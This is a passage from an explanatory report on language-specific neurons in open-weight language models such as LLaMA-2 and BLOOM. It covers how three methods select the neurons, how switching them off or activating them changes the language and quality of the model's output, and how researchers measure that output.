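# What happens to a language model's output language when its language-specific neurons are switched off

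## What are language-specific neurons, and what does it mean to switch them off?

In *Language-Specific Neurons*, Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024) identified about 1% of the 2.29 million neurons in LLaMA-2 70B, a language model from Meta, as belonging mainly to one or two of seven languages. Of these, 5,153 belonged to Chinese, or roughly 0.2% of all the model's neurons. The model usually answers a Chinese question in Chinese, but when the researchers set the Chinese neurons to zero, it slipped into English partway through its reply.

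A language-specific neuron is one that a given method assigns to one language, or to a few, because it behaves differently on text in those languages. Most methods compare how often each neuron is active on texts in several languages, so the label records only a correlation. Switching a neuron off, which papers call ablation, deactivation or masking, means overwriting its value while the model runs, without changing the trained weights. Experimenters then look at what the model writes to find out whether it needs the neuron. Overwriting the value requires access to the model's internals, so the experiments use models with public weights, such as Llama, Mistral, BLOOM and Gemma.

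### The neuron and its formula

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It turns each token into a vector, a list of up to several thousand numbers, and carries that vector up through a stack of layers. Each layer has two blocks. The attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward block then works on each token separately. Neither block replaces the vector. Each adds something to it, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write in two lines (leaving out a rescaling step):

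x_mid = x + attention(x)

x_next = x_mid + feedforward(x_mid)

This running vector is the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts it into a score for every token in the vocabulary, picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Nothing in this procedure fixes the language of the whole reply, so an answer is in French only because the model picked a French token at each step.

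The neurons in question sit in the feed-forward block. Older models compute it as act(xW₁)W₂, where W₁ and W₂ are tables of trained weights and act is a simple non-linear function. Most recent ones use a gated form, which goes back to *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020):

h = (act(xW₁) ⊙ xW₃)W₂

W₁ and W₃ each turn the vector x into a longer list of numbers. The operator ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry, and W₂ returns the result to the original length. The PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen families adopted one version of this design, SwiGLU (*Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?*, 2026).

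Each entry of the longer list is one neuron. If aⱼ stands for the number in entry j after the multiplication, and vⱼ for row j of W₂, the same formula becomes a plain sum:

h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) treats each neuron as a key that matches some pattern in the input, paired with a value that the layer adds to its output. In *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis*, Tezuka and Inoue (2025) apply this description to gated feed-forward layers, writing the output as a sum of terms aⱼvⱼ. Training fixes the vectors vⱼ, and only the activations aⱼ change from token to token. Setting aⱼ to zero therefore removes neuron j's term from the sum.

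A toy case with two neurons and a two-number residual stream makes this concrete. Suppose that a larger first number favours French tokens and a larger second number favours English ones. The stream enters the layer as (1, 2), so English leads. For neuron 1 the gate gives 2 and the other factor gives 1.5, hence an activation of 3, and its fixed vector is (1, 0). Neuron 2 has an activation of 1 and the vector (0, 1). The layer adds 3 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1) = (3, 1), the stream leaves as (4, 3), and French is now ahead. Here is what happens when somebody overwrites neuron 1:

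| Activation of neuron 1 | Stream after the layer | Leading language |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (untouched) | (4, 3) | French, by 1 |
| 0 (zero ablation) | (1, 3) | English, by 2 |
| −1 (negative value) | (0, 3) | English, by 3 |
| 0.5 (its average on other languages) | (1.5, 3) | English, by 1.5 |

If the stream had entered as (4, 2), with earlier layers already leaning towards French, zero ablation would have left it at (4, 3), and the model would have continued in French. The same ablation can therefore change the language of one token but not the next.

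In a real model, no single number in the stream stands for French. Every later layer takes the altered stream as its input, so a simple subtraction in one layer becomes a complicated change a few layers later. Experimenters also usually overwrite the neurons at every token, including those in the prompt. The ablation then affects how the model processes the question as well as how it words the answer.

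Papers also differ on what counts as a neuron. Tang and colleagues call a neuron active when the gate, act(xW₁), is above zero, whereas Tezuka and Inoue treat the whole product of the gate and the second factor as the neuron. This difference matters only when neurons are fixed at a value other than zero. A zero gate always makes the product zero, but a gate fixed at −1 makes it positive whenever the second factor is negative. Tang and colleagues count about 352,000 neurons in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, while Kojima, Okimura and colleagues (2024), in *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models*, list 1,359,872 for the same model. The larger figure equals the number of outputs of all the weight matrices in the layers, including attention, so "less than 1% of the neurons" is a different quantity in the two papers.

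### Ways of switching a neuron off

Zero ablation is the simplest and most common choice. However, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) makes the general point that there is no reason to expect zero to be a component's resting state. In a SwiGLU layer, a neuron's activation can be positive or negative, so zero may fall in the middle of its usual range.

In *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B to answer questions in English, then tested it in other languages. During the tests, they set the neurons specific to each language to various values, including zero and the 10th percentile, which is low in the neuron's own range for that language. In Vietnamese, the share of exactly correct answers was 41% with no intervention, 32% at zero and only 10% at the 10th percentile. They conclude that setting a neuron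 to zero may not really switch it off. In Hindi, however, zero did more damage, with 38% correct with no intervention, 23% at zero and 37% at the 10th percentile. In Chinese, the two values did equal damage. The choice of value clearly matters, but neither value was consistently more damaging.

Some experimenters, such as Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) in *Language Arithmetics*, set the neurons of the unwanted language to zero or to a small negative number. A negative activation removes the neuron's term and also subtracts the neuron's vector from the stream. In the toy case, this is the step from (1, 3) to (0, 3). If a model stops writing in French under this treatment, it has been pushed away from French, so the result is weaker evidence that it needed the neuron than if the neuron had only been set to zero.

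Mean replacement sets the activation to its average on text in other languages. A median would also work and be less sensitive to a few extreme values. A neuron may do some general work in every language as well as its special work in one, and mean replacement can preserve the general part. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that averaging deletes the information that varies across the reference texts and keeps what is constant, whereas zero deletes both. The choice of reference texts therefore matters a great deal. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, replaced the activations of Hindi neurons with their averages on English alone. This replaces a Hindi signal with an English one, so if the model switches to English, the replacement values may have contributed. This is less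 of a concern with an average over many languages.

Even a neuron's average activation can be a value it rarely takes, and setting thousands of neurons to their averages at once may produce a combination that never occurred in training. Garbled text might then come from this unusual combination rather than from the missing information. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) raises this problem for both zero and mean ablation, and its main analysis instead gives each neuron the value it takes on a matched alternative input. For language, the natural match would be a translation, but a sentence and its translation seldom have the same number of tokens, which makes the swap awkward.

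Activation, the opposite operation, raises a neuron to the level it usually has on a target language, to push the model towards that language. Kojima and colleagues fix each neuron at its median activation on the target language. This resembles mean replacement, but it doesn't switch the neuron off, because the median comes from the target language itself. Gurgurov and colleagues add the neuron's average activation on the target language to its current activation.

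Ablation tests whether the model needs the neurons to write a language, while activation tests whether they are enough to make it write that language. Either can be true without the other. Many experiments combine the two operations, which makes their effects hard to separate. When Gurgurov and colleagues tried to force Llama 3.1 to answer in a chosen language, activation alone succeeded in 43% of cases. Also ablating the neurons for the question's language raised this to 55%, so only the 12-point increase is evidence about ablation.

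### What can happen to the output

When the neurons for one language, the target language, are switched off, the model sometimes still writes in that language, either as well as before or with more mistakes. Four terms describe what happens when it doesn't keep to the target language. The examples are invented.

- **Loss of input-language fidelity:** the model no longer reliably answers in the language of the prompt when nobody has asked for another. To "Où est la gare ?" it replies "The station is on the left."
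- **Language switching:** the output moves wholly into another language, from the start or from some point on. "La gare est à gauche. The ticket office closes at six, so bring cash."
- **Code-switching:** the output alternates between languages within a passage or sentence. "La gare est next to the post office, mais elle ferme early le dimanche."
- **Mixed-script output:** the text combines writing systems, sometimes within one word. "Вокзal нахodится слеva", which is Russian for "The station is on the left" with Latin letters inside the words.

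Fidelity is a property of the model over many prompts. The other terms describe a single piece of text, and several can apply to the same reply. Linguists use "code-switching" for something bilingual people do competently and often on purpose. Marchisio, Ko and colleagues (2024) reserve the word for that meaning in *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs*. They call the model's version "language confusion" and classify it by whether it affects a whole response, a line or a word. When "code-switching" is applied to an ablated model, it describes only how the text looks.

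### How researchers measure the output

Reading thousands of replies in twenty languages is impractical, so most experiments identify the language automatically. They usually use fastText, a free classifier that gives a text a language label and a confidence score. Kojima and colleagues count a text as being in the target language if the score is above 0.5. A single label for a whole reply doesn't show whether it mixes languages, so a text that is two-thirds French and one-third English may count as French.

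Marchisio and colleagues check each line separately and report the line-level pass rate, the share of responses in which every line is in the right language. *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* (2025) also reports line-level accuracy, the share of all lines that are in the right language. The two measures can differ widely. If each of ten ten-line responses has one line in the wrong language, line-level accuracy is 90% but the pass rate is zero.

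Marchisio and colleagues apply fastText only to sequences of more than four words, because it is less precise on shorter ones. Gurgurov and colleagues ran it on answers to questions such as "Where are you from?", and one answer they print as a success, "Ich komme aus Deutschland", has only four words.

Identifying the language of a single word is harder still. *Large Language Models are Easily Confused* (2024) splits text into words, using a separate tool for languages such as Chinese, Japanese and Korean, and then labels each word with Lingua, a classifier that is better than fastText on single words but covers 75 languages rather than 176. Marchisio and colleagues judged word-level identification too unreliable and wrote two rules instead. In languages with a non-Latin script, they look for English dictionary words, and in Latin-script languages, they look for characters from outside the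 script. Neither rule detects Spanish words in a French sentence. The rules may also miss a hybrid like "вокзal", which is in no English dictionary, and ablation is known to produce such words.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts an existing text. The experimenter runs the model over the text and records the probability it gives to each token that actually comes next. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative logarithm of those probabilities. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/20 has a perplexity of 20, and higher is worse. Tang and colleagues computed it on a million tokens of Wikipedia per language. The measure takes little compute and can detect damage too slight to change any visible word, but it cannot show what the model would have written. If perplexity rises on French text, the model might produce clumsy French, fluent English or gibberish.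 Perplexity can also rise without a matching fall in task scores, as Mondal and colleagues found under zero ablation.

Perplexity can also be misleading. In the smallest model that Verma and colleagues tested, replacing the Hindi neurons' values with English averages cut perplexity to 0.31 of its normal level, whereas in Llama-3-8B the same operation multiplied it by 7.7. The drop looks like an improvement in Hindi, but many of the smallest model's continuations had turned into fluent English, which is easier for the model to predict. That explanation works if perplexity was measured on the model's own continuations. On a fixed Hindi text, a shift towards English should raise perplexity.

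The third measure is a score from a second model acting as judge. Tang and colleagues had GPT-4 rate answers to open-ended questions from 1 to 10. The score can reflect grammar, sense and usefulness together, which neither of the other measures attempts, but it doesn't show which of them went wrong, and it may ignore whether the answer is in the right language. The unmodified LLaMA-2 70B scored 4.16 on Indonesian questions, close to its 4.30 on Chinese ones, although only 40% of its answers to the Indonesian questions were in Indonesian. The scores are also noisy. Switching off randomly chosen neurons raised the Indonesian score to 4.42, so a shift of a quarter of a point is not evidence of an effect. Switching off the Chinese neurons lowered the score on Chinese questions from 4.30 to 2.46, a much larger change.

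## How do researchers find the neurons that belong to one language?

Much of the later work builds on three selection methods from 2024. Tang and colleagues count how often a neuron is active in each language. Kojima and colleagues test how well a neuron's activation separates one language from the others. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, in *How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?*, measure how much a layer's output changes without the neuron. All three groups select neurons while the model processes input text, before they look at anything it generates.

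### Counting how often a neuron is active

Tang and colleagues call their score language activation probability entropy, or LAPE. It is low when a neuron is active mainly on one or two languages. They ran 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text per language through each model, in English, Chinese, French, Spanish, Vietnamese, Indonesian and Japanese. They mostly used base models, which have had no later training to follow instructions. The calculation goes as follows:

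1. For each neuron and each language, find p, the share of tokens on which the neuron's gate is above zero.
2. Divide the neuron's seven shares by their sum, so that the results, p′, add up to 1.
3. Compute the entropy of these seven numbers: LAPE = −(p′₁ log p′₁ + … + p′₇ log p′₇).
4. Drop neurons that are rarely active in every language, and keep the 1% with the lowest scores.

Suppose that a neuron is active on 60% of tokens in French, 20% in Spanish, 5% in each of three other languages, and 3% and 2% in the last two. These shares already add up to 1, so step 2 changes nothing. The seven terms of the entropy come to 0.306 + 0.322 + 3 × 0.150 + 0.105 + 0.078, or about 1.26. A neuron with equal shares in all seven languages has the highest possible score, log 7, or about 1.95. Some other invented neurons show what the score rewards:

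| Share of tokens on which the neuron is active | LAPE |
|---|---|
| 60% in French, 20% in Spanish, 2–5% elsewhere | 1.26 |
| 6% in French, 2% in Spanish, 0.2–0.5% elsewhere | 1.26 |
| 60% in Chinese, 60% in Japanese, never elsewhere | 0.69 |
| 90% in English, 40% in each of the others | 1.89 |

The neuron in the second row is almost always inactive but scores the same as the one in the first, because dividing by the sum removes information about how active a neuron is overall. The activity filter in step 4 excludes such neurons. Tang and colleagues set the threshold at the 95th percentile of all activation probabilities, which was 0.515 in LLaMA-2 70B. They assign a neuron to every language in which its activation probability exceeds the threshold. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025), which applies LAPE to code models, gives thresholds of 0.531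 for CodeLlama 7B and 0.554 for Llama 3.1 8B. To be selected in any of these models, a neuron must be active on more than half of the tokens in at least one language. LAPE can therefore find a neuron that responds to French in general, but not one that responds only to French subjunctives, which are too rare to meet the threshold.

The third row shows that a neuron that activates equally often for two languages can score lower than one that activates much more often for one language than for any other. Shared neurons are common among those that LAPE selects. In LLaMA-2 70B, Tang and colleagues found about 23,000 neurons, but the counts for the seven languages add up to 34,527, so each neuron belongs to about 1.5 languages on average. About a quarter of the Chinese and Japanese neurons overlap, which they attribute to the characters the two languages share.

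The counts also differ greatly between English and the other languages. The BLOOM figures in this table are sums of the counts Tang and colleagues give for each layer. They left out Japanese for BLOOM, which had no Japanese in its training data.

| Language | Share of LLaMA-2 training text | Neurons in LLaMA-2 70B | Share of BLOOM training text | Neurons in BLOOM 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 89.70% | 836 | 33.68% | 445 |
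| Chinese | 0.13% | 5,153 | 18.13% | 653 |
| French | 0.16% | 6,082 | 14.46% | 680 |
| Spanish | 0.13% | 6,154 | 12.16% | 918 |
| Vietnamese | 0.08% | 4,980 | 3.04% | 551 |
| Indonesian | 0.03% | 6,106 | 1.39% | 2,823 |
| Japanese | 0.10% | 5,216 | – | – |

Tang and colleagues speculate that English needs fewer neurons of its own because it is the dominant language of LLaMA-2. The results for BLOOM give this some support, since English again has the fewest and Indonesian, which has the least training text, has by far the most. Vietnamese doesn't fit, because it has fewer neurons than Chinese despite having a sixth as much text.

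Part of the explanation may be how LAPE scores neurons. If a model also uses many of its English neurons for other languages, those neurons will look like the one in the last row of the invented examples. That neuron is clearly most active on English, but it would not be selected because its score of 1.89 is close to the maximum. LAPE also counts every negative activation as inactivity. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) compares the full range of a neuron's activations across languages, and 63–72% of the English neurons it identifies have a negative average activation on English text. LAPE found only 61 English neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, and replacing their activations with averages from other languages did no measurable damage to English. The low count is therefore poor evidence that a model has few neurons devoted to English.

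Tang and colleagues chose LAPE after comparing it with several alternatives on LLaMA-2 7B. One selected every neuron active on more than 95% of a language's tokens. Another also used entropy, but computed it from average activations. A third selected weights that changed little when they trained the model further in one or two of the languages, but a lot when they trained it in the others. For each method, they switched off 1% of the neurons or weights and measured perplexity. LAPE was the only method whose damage fell mainly on the target language. With average activations, for example, switching off the Indonesian neurons also harmed Spanish. This is a good reason to prefer LAPE for damaging one language selectively, but we can't tell from perplexity which method best finds the neurons that decide the output language.

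### Ranking neurons by how well they separate languages

Kojima and colleagues needed much less text, just 500 short passages in each of six languages (English, German, French, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese). They drew half from a collection of paraphrases and half from a translation dataset. For each passage, they averaged each neuron's output over all the tokens, giving one number per neuron per passage.

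To score a neuron for French, they in effect sort all 3,000 passages by this number, from highest to lowest. At each French passage in the list, they note what share of the passages so far are French. The mean of these 500 shares is the neuron's average precision. The score is 1 if the French passages fill the first 500 places and about 0.09 if they fill the last 500. A random order gives about 0.17, the share of French in the collection.

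A neuron at the bottom of this scale separates French from the other languages as well as one at the top, because its output is always lowest on French. Kojima and colleagues therefore select the 1,000 neurons with the highest scores and the 1,000 with the lowest. The top group tends to have positive outputs on the target language, and the bottom group negative ones. The score depends only on how a neuron's outputs rank the passages, not on whether those outputs are positive, so the method can find neurons that LAPE counts as inactive.

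Because the method selects a fixed number of neurons, every language gets 2,000, whether or not the model has that many specific to it. That is 0.9% of all neurons in the smallest XGLM, a multilingual model from Meta, but only 0.15% in LLaMA-2 7B, by the paper's count. Even German gets 2,000 in BLOOM, whose documented training data contain no German. The method therefore can't show whether one language has more language-specific neurons than another.

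The sets for different languages overlap little. Kojima and colleagues put the overlap at under 5%. That holds for the smallest XGLM, where the largest overlap is 93 neurons out of 2,000, but in their figures for the smallest BLOOM, French and Spanish share 168 neurons, or 8.4%.

### What happened when Kojima and colleagues activated their neurons

They then activated the selected neurons, fixing each at its median output on the target language, to see whether the model would write in that language. In the first experiment, each model wrote 100 texts per language, with no prompt except the marker that opens a text. The table gives the percentage of texts in the target language, averaged over all six languages.

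| Model | No change | Top 1,000 | Bottom 1,000 | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGLM 564M | 9.3 | 80.3 | 38.5 | 88.3 |
| BLOOM 1.7B | 12.3 | 55.0 | 59.5 | 92.7 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 14.5 | 15.3 | 20.5 | 35.7 |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 12.2 | 19.7 | 16.2 | 22.0 |

The bottom group sometimes had the larger effect on the output language. Activating the top 1,000 Chinese neurons in BLOOM 1.7B cut the share of Chinese texts from 6% to 1%, while activating the bottom 1,000 raised it to 89%. A search limited to neurons with high outputs on Chinese would have missed the bottom 1,000.

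The multilingual models responded far more strongly than LLaMA-2, which writes mostly English when given no prompt. In LLaMA-2's 7-billion-parameter version, Chinese rose from 0% to 50% of texts, but French only from 2% to 7%. The target language generally became more frequent as the researchers enlarged each group to somewhere between 1,000 and 10,000 neurons. Beyond that, the text degraded and eventually collapsed.

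LLaMA-2 did much better in a second experiment, where the prompt asked it to translate an English sentence "into a target language" without naming one. Kojima and colleagues measured translation quality with BLEU, which scores a translation's overlap with a human reference from 0 to 100. Activating the French neurons in LLaMA-2 7B raised the share of French answers from 1% to 58% and BLEU from 4.1 to 21.5. Activating the Chinese neurons raised the share of Chinese answers from 1% to 76%. The neurons evidently have more influence when the task already calls for a language other than English.

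BLOOM 1.7B also switched to German in 56% of cases, up from none, but this did not improve its translations, and its BLEU score stayed at 1.3. It tended to write text unrelated to the sentence or to repeat the English. The smallest XGLM often wrote just the word "Deutsch".

The 2,000 neurons lost most of their influence when the prompt named the output language. Asked to translate into German, LLaMA-2 7B wrote in another language at most 3% of the time, whichever neurons the researchers activated. Activating the German neurons raised the share of German answers from 96% to 99% but made the translations worse, cutting BLEU from 32.8 to 24.4. But when the model was asked for Japanese with the Chinese neurons activated, it wrote Chinese 96% of the time. Kojima and colleagues suggest that this happened because the two languages activate similar neurons in this model, where their sets overlap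 more than those of other pairs.

In *Can Language Neuron Intervention Reduce Non-Target Language Output?*, Xie, Kim and colleagues (2025) chose this method over LAPE because it had a stronger effect in their preliminary tests. They tried groups of 50 to 1,000 neurons and also settled on 1,000.

### Measuring how much a neuron contributes

Neither activation frequency nor average precision takes account of what a neuron adds to the residual stream. A neuron can be active on every French token and still make almost no difference, if its fixed vector is short. Zhao and colleagues address this with parallel language-specific neuron detection, or PLND. They define a neuron's importance for a document as the size of the change in its layer's output when they remove it:

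importance = ‖output without the neuron − output with the neuron‖

In the feed-forward block, removing neuron j takes away the term aⱼvⱼ, so the neuron's importance on a single token is the absolute value of its activation aⱼ times the length of its vector vⱼ. An activation of 3 or −3 with the vector (1, 0) gives an importance of 3. This shortcut gives the importance of all the neurons in a single run, which is what "parallel" refers to. Testing hundreds of thousands of them one at a time would be very slow.

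PLND also covers the attention block, where a neuron is one row or column of a weight matrix. Removing a column from the matrices that control attention changes how much weight the model gives to each earlier token, and Zhao and colleagues use the size of that change to approximate the neuron's importance. They use the same definition of a neuron in the feed-forward block. What this report calls one neuron therefore counts more than once there, because it has a column in one matrix and a row in another.

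Under PLND, a neuron belongs to French if its importance reaches a set threshold on every document in a French collection. The collections come from web pages and range from 20,000 documents for Chinese, Spanish and Russian to 180,000 for English, which was enough to cover most of each language's vocabulary. Unlike LAPE, PLND appears to find many English neurons. Zhao and colleagues infer this from how the neuron sets for different languages overlap.

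The selection rule doesn't compare languages, so a neuron that is essential for all text passes the test in French and in every other language. In the main experiment, Zhao and colleagues switched off about 0.13% of the neurons in Vicuna, a chat model built on LLaMA-2, and had it summarise news articles in French, Chinese, Spanish and Russian. Its average score for overlap with reference summaries fell from 26.6 to 0.37, whereas switching off the same number of random neurons left it at 26.7. The selected neurons are clearly important, but the comparison includes no English summaries, so it doesn't show whether the model had lost one language or the ability to write at all.

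Zhao and colleagues examined the neurons common to every language they studied, which make up 0.02% of the total. In Mistral, switching off a language's neurons lowered accuracy on maths problems in languages other than English by an average of 8.0 points. When they left the common neurons on, the loss was still 7.6 points. Accuracy in English barely changed in either case. They conclude that the common neurons don't serve general reasoning.

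However, both versions of this test left the attention neurons in the middle layers switched on, and those are the neurons whose specificity is most doubtful. When Zhao and colleagues switched off only those neurons in Vicuna, accuracy on general-knowledge questions fell by 9.2 points in the other languages and by 24.1 points in English. They take such results to mean that the model solves problems in English in these layers, whatever the language of the question. Even if they are right, these neurons are hardly specific to Spanish or Chinese, since switching them off hurts English most.

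### Why the methods select different neurons

The three methods differ in what they count, how much text they need and which neurons they are bound to miss.

| | LAPE | Average precision | PLND |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What counts as a neuron** | The gate of one feed-forward unit | One output of any weight matrix in the layers, including attention | One row or column of a weight matrix, including attention |
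| **Text for each language** | 100 million tokens | 500 short passages | 20,000–180,000 documents |
| **Selection rule** | Active on many tokens in one or a few languages, and on few in the others | Output highest or lowest on one language | Large effect on the layer's output in every document |
| **Number selected** | 1% of neurons, divided unevenly between languages | 2,000 per language | All above a threshold |
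| **What it misses** | Differences among negative activations, or among positive ones; neurons active on a minority of tokens | Neurons with a distinctive middling output; many neurons that several languages share | Whether a neuron matters equally in other languages |

Because LAPE uses only the sign of the activation, it also excludes neurons for languages other than English. Suppose a neuron's gate is always positive, at about 2 on French text and 0.2 on everything else. The neuron distinguishes French perfectly, but its activation probability is 100% in all seven languages, so LAPE gives it the worst possible score. The sign is also informative only at the gate. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* reports that the gate is above zero about 25% of the time overall, and that the rate varies between languages. The gate is then multiplied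 by the second factor to give the number that scales the neuron's vector. This product is positive about half the time in every language, so its sign does little to help LAPE distinguish between them.

Neurons shared between languages cause a different problem in each method. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) points out that LAPE counts a neuron as specific to several languages at once if its score is low enough. Ablating the "Chinese neurons" then also removes some of the Japanese ones. Average precision tends to exclude shared neurons, because a neuron with equally high outputs on Chinese and Japanese mixes the two languages' passages in its ranking and scores only about 0.5 for each. PLND includes shared neurons but doesn't distinguish them from neurons that serve one language.

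Which neurons count as language-specific also depends on the languages compared. Tang and colleagues note that LAPE has no absolute standard for a single language. A neuron that responds to both Spanish and Portuguese will look specific to Spanish in their experiments, because Portuguese isn't among their seven languages. Average precision, used with six languages, has the same limitation.

Among later methods, *CRANE* (2026) selects neurons by relevance instead of activation, and others apply scores like LAPE to sparse autoencoder features, which are directions in the model's internal state that an auxiliary network has learned. Two experiments on the same language and model may switch off largely different neurons if they use different selection methods. In Llama 3.1 8B, LAPE picked 4,587 neurons for the seven languages and the comparison of full activation distributions picked 2,972, but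 only 989 neurons were in both sets.

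## What does the text look like after a language's neurons are switched off?

The few published outputs from ablated models range from fluent text in the right language to strings of digits. Most come from two papers. Tang and colleagues print an answer from LLaMA-2 70B, and Zeng, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Converging to a Lingua Franca*, print what BLOOM 7B and LLaMA-2 7B wrote after nine short prompts from the Bible. The table arranges their examples roughly from mild to severe.

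| Outcome | What the model wrote | Model | Neurons switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent text in the same language | "what shall we make of this empty space?" | BLOOM 7B | English |
| Poorer text in the same language | "La Luna est la planète sur laquelle vivent les fées" | LLaMA-2 7B | French |
| Alternation between languages and scripts | Traditional Chinese, then English, then "珠my朗ma峰" | LLaMA-2 70B | Chinese |
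| Switch part-way through | "La Bible nous enseigne que la création de la tierra fue obra de Dios" | BLOOM 7B | French |
| Whole answer in another language | "YHWH dijo: Que la luz sea! Y la luz fue." | BLOOM 7B | French |
| Repetition | "The light was the first thing that God created", again and again | LLaMA-2 7B | English |
| No usable text | "1,2,1,2,1,2", or nothing at all | LLaMA-2 7B, BLOOM 7B | French, Chinese |

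The order is debatable because a model that answers in fluent Spanish has lost less than one that repeats a single correct French sentence, even though the Spanish answer is useless to someone who reads only French. The categories also overlap, since the Spanish answer in the table is itself a loop.

Little is known about how often each outcome occurs, because most papers report perplexity or task scores and print few or no outputs. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* identifies the output language, but only for experiments that also activate a second language's neurons. The examples in the table come from two papers that used base versions of older models, BLOOM (2022) and LLaMA-2 (2023). There is some evidence of a similar range of outcomes in newer models. Tezuka and Inoue, who select neurons by a different method, mention gibberish,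 repetition and coherent answers in another language.

### The Everest answer

Tang and colleagues asked LLaMA-2 70B, in Simplified Chinese, the script of mainland China, to imagine being a climber on the summit of Mount Everest and to describe its emotions and the view. The unmodified model answered in the same script, writing as a climber who had reached the summit and had felt very excited and proud.

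With the Chinese neurons set to zero, the model began with the same sentence, but in Traditional characters, the script of Taiwan and Hong Kong. The word for "summit", for example, changed from 顶峰 to 頂峰. The model then repeated this in English: "I am a mountaineer who has climbed to the top of Mount Everest".

In the third sentence, the model returns to Traditional Chinese and writes that the climber felt very excited and gratified. In the middle of the sentence, it writes the mountain's Chinese name, 珠穆朗瑪峰, as 珠my朗ma峰, with Latin letters in place of two of the five characters. "Ma" is the spelling of 瑪 in pinyin, the standard romanisation of Chinese, and "my" is close to "mu", the pinyin for 穆.

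Tang and colleagues describe the result as a chaotic mixture and a sign of severe degradation in Simplified Chinese. The description is fair for Simplified Chinese, since none of the Chinese sentences keeps to it. But the model could still write some Chinese. Two of the three sentences are mainly in Chinese and grammatically sound, and the answer still fits the question. This is a single example, which the researchers presumably chose because it was striking.

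### Bible verses without English, French or Chinese neurons

Zeng and colleagues looked for neurons that respond consistently to one language. They ran 100 Bible verses through the model in each of nine languages and measured how much each neuron contributed to the similarity between verses in the same language. A neuron counts as French if its contribution for French is more than two standard deviations above its average over the nine languages. This gave 14,040 French neurons in BLOOM 7B, or 2.9% of the total. Tang and colleagues found only 680 in the same model, so Zeng and colleagues switched off about twenty times as many.

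The prompts were three verses or part-verses from the opening of Genesis, each in English, French and Chinese, and the models continued each one for 64 tokens. This is an unusual test because the models have probably seen the passage many times in training and may partly be reciting it.

With the English neurons off, BLOOM continued all three English verses in English. After the second verse, the unmodified model continued with "Let there be light", as Genesis does. The ablated model instead made up a dialogue, in fluent English, in which the Spirit asks what to make of the empty space and decides to turn man into a living being. LLaMA-2 also stayed in English, but after two of the three verses it kept repeating one sentence. In one reply the sentence was about the Spirit of God moving over the deep, and in the other it was about light being the first thing that God created. The unmodified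 LLaMA-2 did not repeat itself this way after either verse.

Removing the French neurons had a very different effect on BLOOM, which ended up in Spanish after every French prompt. After the second prompt, it wrote the book's title in Spanish, as "Génesis", then began a sentence in French and switched to Spanish between "la création de la" and "tierra". It then repeated in Spanish that God is the creator of the earth. After the third prompt, "Dieu dit: Que la lumière soit! Et la lumière fut", the whole reply was an almost word-for-word Spanish translation of the prompt, repeated until the 64-token limit.

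LLaMA-2 responded to the same three French prompts in three different ways. In one reply, it wrote simple French with section headings and said that humans and animals live on the Earth, while fairies and elves live on the Moon. It called the Moon "Luna", as in Spanish or Italian, instead of "Lune". In the second, it alternated between the digits 1 and 2. In the third, it repeated the English title of a short story, "The Gift of the Magi", with the date 1990. These replies differ too much for any one of them to show what generally happens when the model's French neurons are switched off.

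The damage was most severe in Chinese. Zeng and colleagues write that both models produced malformed or incomplete codes instead of correct characters. In UTF-8, the usual way of storing text, a Chinese character normally takes three bytes. A model can write a rare character one byte at a time, and if it gets a byte wrong or leaves one out, the result is unreadable. One of BLOOM's three replies was blank, and one of LLaMA-2's was a string of 1s.

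But their description is too sweeping. BLOOM's reply to the first Chinese prompt includes readable Chinese, in which God rests on the seventh day, begins to create life on the eighth and rests again on the ninth. The ablated model wrote in Simplified characters, although the prompt and the unmodified model's reply were in Traditional ones. In the Everest answer, the script changed from Simplified to Traditional, so switching off "Chinese neurons" evidently doesn't push models towards one particular script.

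Zeng and colleagues also tested each prompt with the neurons of the other two languages switched off. English prompts still led to English text when the French or Chinese neurons were off, and BLOOM still continued French prompts in French when its English or Chinese neurons were off. The change to Spanish therefore depended on which neurons were off.

Repetition is harder to attribute to the ablation, because the unmodified models also repeated themselves. In Chinese, unmodified BLOOM wrote several times that God had created us, and unmodified LLaMA-2 repeated the characters for "yin" and "yang". Tang and colleagues discouraged repetition by penalising tokens that the model had already used, so their outputs may understate the problem. The ablation may not have caused all the broken characters either. With the French or English neurons off, a few of LLaMA-2's Chinese replies end in a broken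 character, probably because the 64-token limit cut it off.

### Perplexity and the damage to other languages

Perplexity shows a much more orderly pattern than these samples. Tang and colleagues switched off each language's neurons in turn and measured perplexity across languages. In LLaMA-2, this raised perplexity mainly in the language whose neurons were switched off, and they found the same pattern in BLOOM, Mistral, OPT and Phi-2. The clearest exception was that switching off the Chinese neurons also harmed Japanese, and vice versa. As Tang and colleagues raised the share of neurons treated as language-specific, up to 10%, switching off the French ones harmed French more and also began to harm Spanish.

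Zeng and colleagues made a similar grid for BLOOM 7B and give the numbers. These are the results for six of their nine languages:

| Neurons switched off | Share of all neurons | Rise in perplexity in that language | Largest rise in another language |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3.2% | 22% | 5% |
| French | 2.9% | 20% | 2% |
| Spanish | 1.5% | 17% | 6% |
| Chinese | 6.3% | 47% | 7% |
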